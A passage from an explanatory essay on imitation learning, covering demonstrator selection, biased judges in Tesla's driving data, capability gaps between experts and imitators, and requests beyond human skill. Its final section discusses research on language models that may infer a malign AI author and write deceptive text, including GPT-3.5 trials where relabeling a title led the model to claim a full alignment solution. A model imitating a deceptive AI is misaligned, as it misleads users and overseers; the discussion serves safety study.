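Measuring four times recovers most of what is lost by measuring only once, so the problem is small for chess players with hundreds of rated games. It is more serious in robotics, where an operator may record only a few attempts. If one operator succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 70 percent, the weaker one will have more successes about 24 percent of the time when each makes ten attempts. With 100 attempts each, that falls to about 6 percent.

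Noisy selection is much better than none, and stricter selection can make up for some of the noise. The top hundredth of demonstrators on a single measurement would appear to be 754 points above average but would really be 377 above, which is still better than a perfect choice of the top tenth. However, selecting the top hundredth leaves only a tenth as much data as selecting the top tenth.

Selecting more strictly can backfire if a few scores contain very large errors. Suppose a software fault adds 2,000 points to the scores of 50 people out of 10,000, regardless of their skill. The top 1,000 would still be about 239 points better than average, because the faulty scores make up only a twentieth of the group. But the top 50 would consist almost entirely of people with faulty scores, whose skill is average. Without the fault, the top 50 would have been about 409 points above average.

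### The need for a judge

Selecting the best demonstrators brings back part of the dependence on approval that imitation was meant to avoid, because someone or something has to decide who is best.

In games, demonstrators can be judged by their results, but a rating rewards whatever wins against the available opponents, including a trap that works only on weak players. Selecting individual games by their result also selects for luck. Russo points out that a policy can copy the actions in successful episodes but can't re-create the lucky events that helped them succeed. Won chess games, for instance, contain more positions where the opponent has just blundered than a clone trained on them will meet in its own games. So the clone gets many examples of finishing off a weakened opponent and fewer of defending a difficult position.

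Driving has no final score, so Tesla had human labelers grade the clips, according to the biography that Greenspun quotes. The biography says Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This standard is easy to understand, but passengers don't award stars for safety alone. Some would give five stars to a driver who speeds to get them to the airport on time.

Reviewers also apply whatever rules their employer gives them. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarizes a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labelers. Tesla allegedly told some of them that the software should ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that it would drive more like a person. If the report is correct, reviewers could still have rated a driver who ignored such signs as a good demonstrator.

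People sometimes disagree about whether a common habit is a mistake. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits such as creeping at stop signs. A passenger may see this as normal driving, even though a traffic officer would consider it a violation. The report gives no figure for how often Tesla's selected drivers did it, so it is not evidence that Tesla's filter failed.

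Tesla still relies on human judges. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, describes hundreds of workers in Utah who mark examples of good and bad driving. In some clips, cars speed or fail to brake before hitting an animal. Former staff said the software had continued to have problems in recent months. Their accounts do not show whether poor selection of examples was the cause, because a driving system can fail for many other reasons.

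A judge is most dangerous when it shares the demonstrators' misconception. In the chess example, suppose reviewers approve 80 percent of the best moves, 70 percent of the blunders (which look good to them too), and 30 percent of the other moves.

| Move | Share of all records | Share of approved records |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 35% | 45% |
| Tempting blunder | 38% | 42% |
| Other moves | 27% | 13% |

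The best move and the blunder both become more common, and the expected score rises only from 0.356 to 0.362. The reviewers have mostly removed moves that looked wrong to them.

Selection limits the harm a bad judge can do. If the judge approves a fraction $f$ of the records, no behavior can become more than $1/f$ times as common as it was. For example, a judge who approves a tenth of the records can make a one-in-a-million behavior at most one in 100,000. A system that searches freely for high approval has no such limit, because it can settle on an action that no demonstrator took.

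The limit weakens when developers repeat the process on a model's own outputs. After four rounds that each keep a tenth of the outputs, the same one-in-a-million behavior could appear in 1 percent of them. With enough rounds, selecting examples becomes similar to optimizing for the judge's approval.

### When the imitator cannot do what the expert did

An expert's action may be good only for someone with the expert's abilities. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in about 3 seconds. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the pile collapses the rest of the time. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

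By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because it then matches the 5 percent of attempts in which the person fails. If it always stacked the blocks slowly, it would never match the person, who never does so. The behavior cloning objective also favors failure if it compares whole attempts. The records contain failures but no slow stacking, so a policy scores better by giving probability to failures than to slow stacking.

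This removes one of the main attractions of imitation, the assurance that the system will never do anything its user wouldn't do. In this example, the robot has to do something the user never does in order to be useful.

One objection is that real robots do not usually compare whole attempts. They learn to predict one command at a time, and a slow movement toward a block is fairly close to a fast one in the same direction. A real clone might therefore stack the blocks slowly, but this depends on how the engineer measures similarity. Treating a slow success as closer to a fast success than a collapse is requires a judgment about what matters in the task, which cannot be learned from the demonstrations alone.

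Christiano suggests two partial solutions. The person could demonstrate with the help of another AI system that controls the basic movements, so that the demonstrator and the imitator have similar physical abilities. Alternatively, the robot could maximize an objective, such as a reward inferred from the demonstrations or a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behavior. He considers maximization a sensible fallback, but it brings back the problem that the reward or the rater may be wrong.

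Choosing a better expert can widen the gap between demonstrator and robot. This robot could copy a careful beginner who takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but not a faster expert. The gap can be smaller than in Christiano's example, though, since robomimic's better operators were also faster, and policies trained on their demonstrations were still more successful.

Experts may also use information that the imitator lacks. Christiano does not regard this as a serious problem, because the system can predict the person's behavior from its own sensor data. But a prediction can be as accurate as the sensors allow and still be useless for the task, as in the earlier experiment with a block outside the robot's view. Choosing the best operators would not have helped in that experiment, because they all looked at the block directly.

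In chess, the missing ability may be looking ahead. Suppose a master gives up a rook because he has calculated a sequence that wins 90 percent of the time, while a safe move would win 60 percent of the time. A clone copies the sacrifice but finds the rest of the sequence only half the time, and loses otherwise. It wins 45 percent of these games, compared with 60 percent if it had copied a cautious club player who chose the safe move. The sacrifice is worth copying only if the clone can complete the sequence more than two thirds of the time.

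A large network can learn to skip much of this calculation. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which networks trained on the judgments of a strong chess program reached grandmaster strength without any search. The gap between expert and imitator can therefore shrink as models and data sets grow. But a larger network still cannot recover information that its sensors never recorded.

### Requests beyond any demonstrator

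Some models let a user ask for more skill than any demonstrator had. Monroe and colleagues describe the top of Maia-3's rating scale, 5000, as the level of a chess engine, while the strongest human players are rated around 3000. A user can request 4000, but there are no human games at that level to show how the model should play.

When the rating is set above any human's, the network extends a pattern it learned from lower ratings. Testing how well it predicts human moves can't show whether the extension is right, because there are no human games at that level. Games against strong programs would be a better test. There is reason for caution, since in the earlier experiments with return conditioning, requesting a return above the data's range sometimes lowered the score.

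With language models, the concern is which author the model infers from the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system that predicts which text would appear in its data, so a prompt is evidence about how the text came to exist. If a user asks for work that no living person could produce, the model may infer that an AI system wrote it.

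Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that people write 99 percent of documents and AI systems 1 percent. One human document in a billion solves a certain hard problem, compared with one AI document in a million. The odds that a document containing the solution came from an AI are

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 10,$$

which is a probability of 91 percent. For ordinary work that people and AI systems produce equally often, the probability is only 1 percent. A request for exceptional work can therefore change the likely author even when the prompt never mentions AI.

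Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predicted AI might have harmful aims. The language model could then produce deceptive text without having such aims itself, by accurately predicting what a deceptive system would write. Their example is a request for a complete, present-day solution to the AI alignment problem. Since nobody is likely to produce one now, the model might predict that a malign superintelligence had tricked everyone into accepting a false one.

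Hubinger and colleagues' trials with GPT-3.5 show that changing the implied author can reverse what a model claims. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. They acknowledge that they don't know whether this was the model's best attempt, and there is no evidence that the label improved the ideas. The model's developers had also fine-tuned it on human feedback, so it may not have been acting as a pure predictor.

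One reply to their argument is that the model could infer a less sinister explanation. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that it might assume that human research is further along, which would limit how strange its explanation has to be. It might also treat the request as fiction or a joke. In informal tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022. But its answers were inconsistent, and it could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. A model that writes fiction in response to a serious request is less dangerous than one that imitates a malign AI, but no more useful.

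The argument also requires two inferences, that an AI wrote the text and that this AI is harmful, and the calculation above supports only the first. A model trained on many ordinary chatbot answers might predict another ordinary chatbot instead of a harmful AI. The argument applies less clearly to models trained extensively by reinforcement learning, because rewards for correct results can change a model's behavior without changing its estimate of who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues leave open how well their account describes models trained on human feedback.

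One proposal is to ask the model for work by people in a world without advanced AI, and to make that request more believable. Developers could mark training documents with their true dates and web addresses, then request a document from a reliable source. They could also remove text that makes the requested situation seem impossible, as long as the model doesn't just learn to predict the filter.

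Hubinger and colleagues think such methods could produce slightly superhuman work. For example, a model might predict what a group of researchers would publish after years on a problem, and this could be better than anything they have written so far. Each step would stay within human ability, even if the final result did not. The prediction would still include the researchers' shared errors unless their work gave them a way to discover those errors. Professional Go players studied their game for decades and kept many shared errors until they saw a program play better moves.
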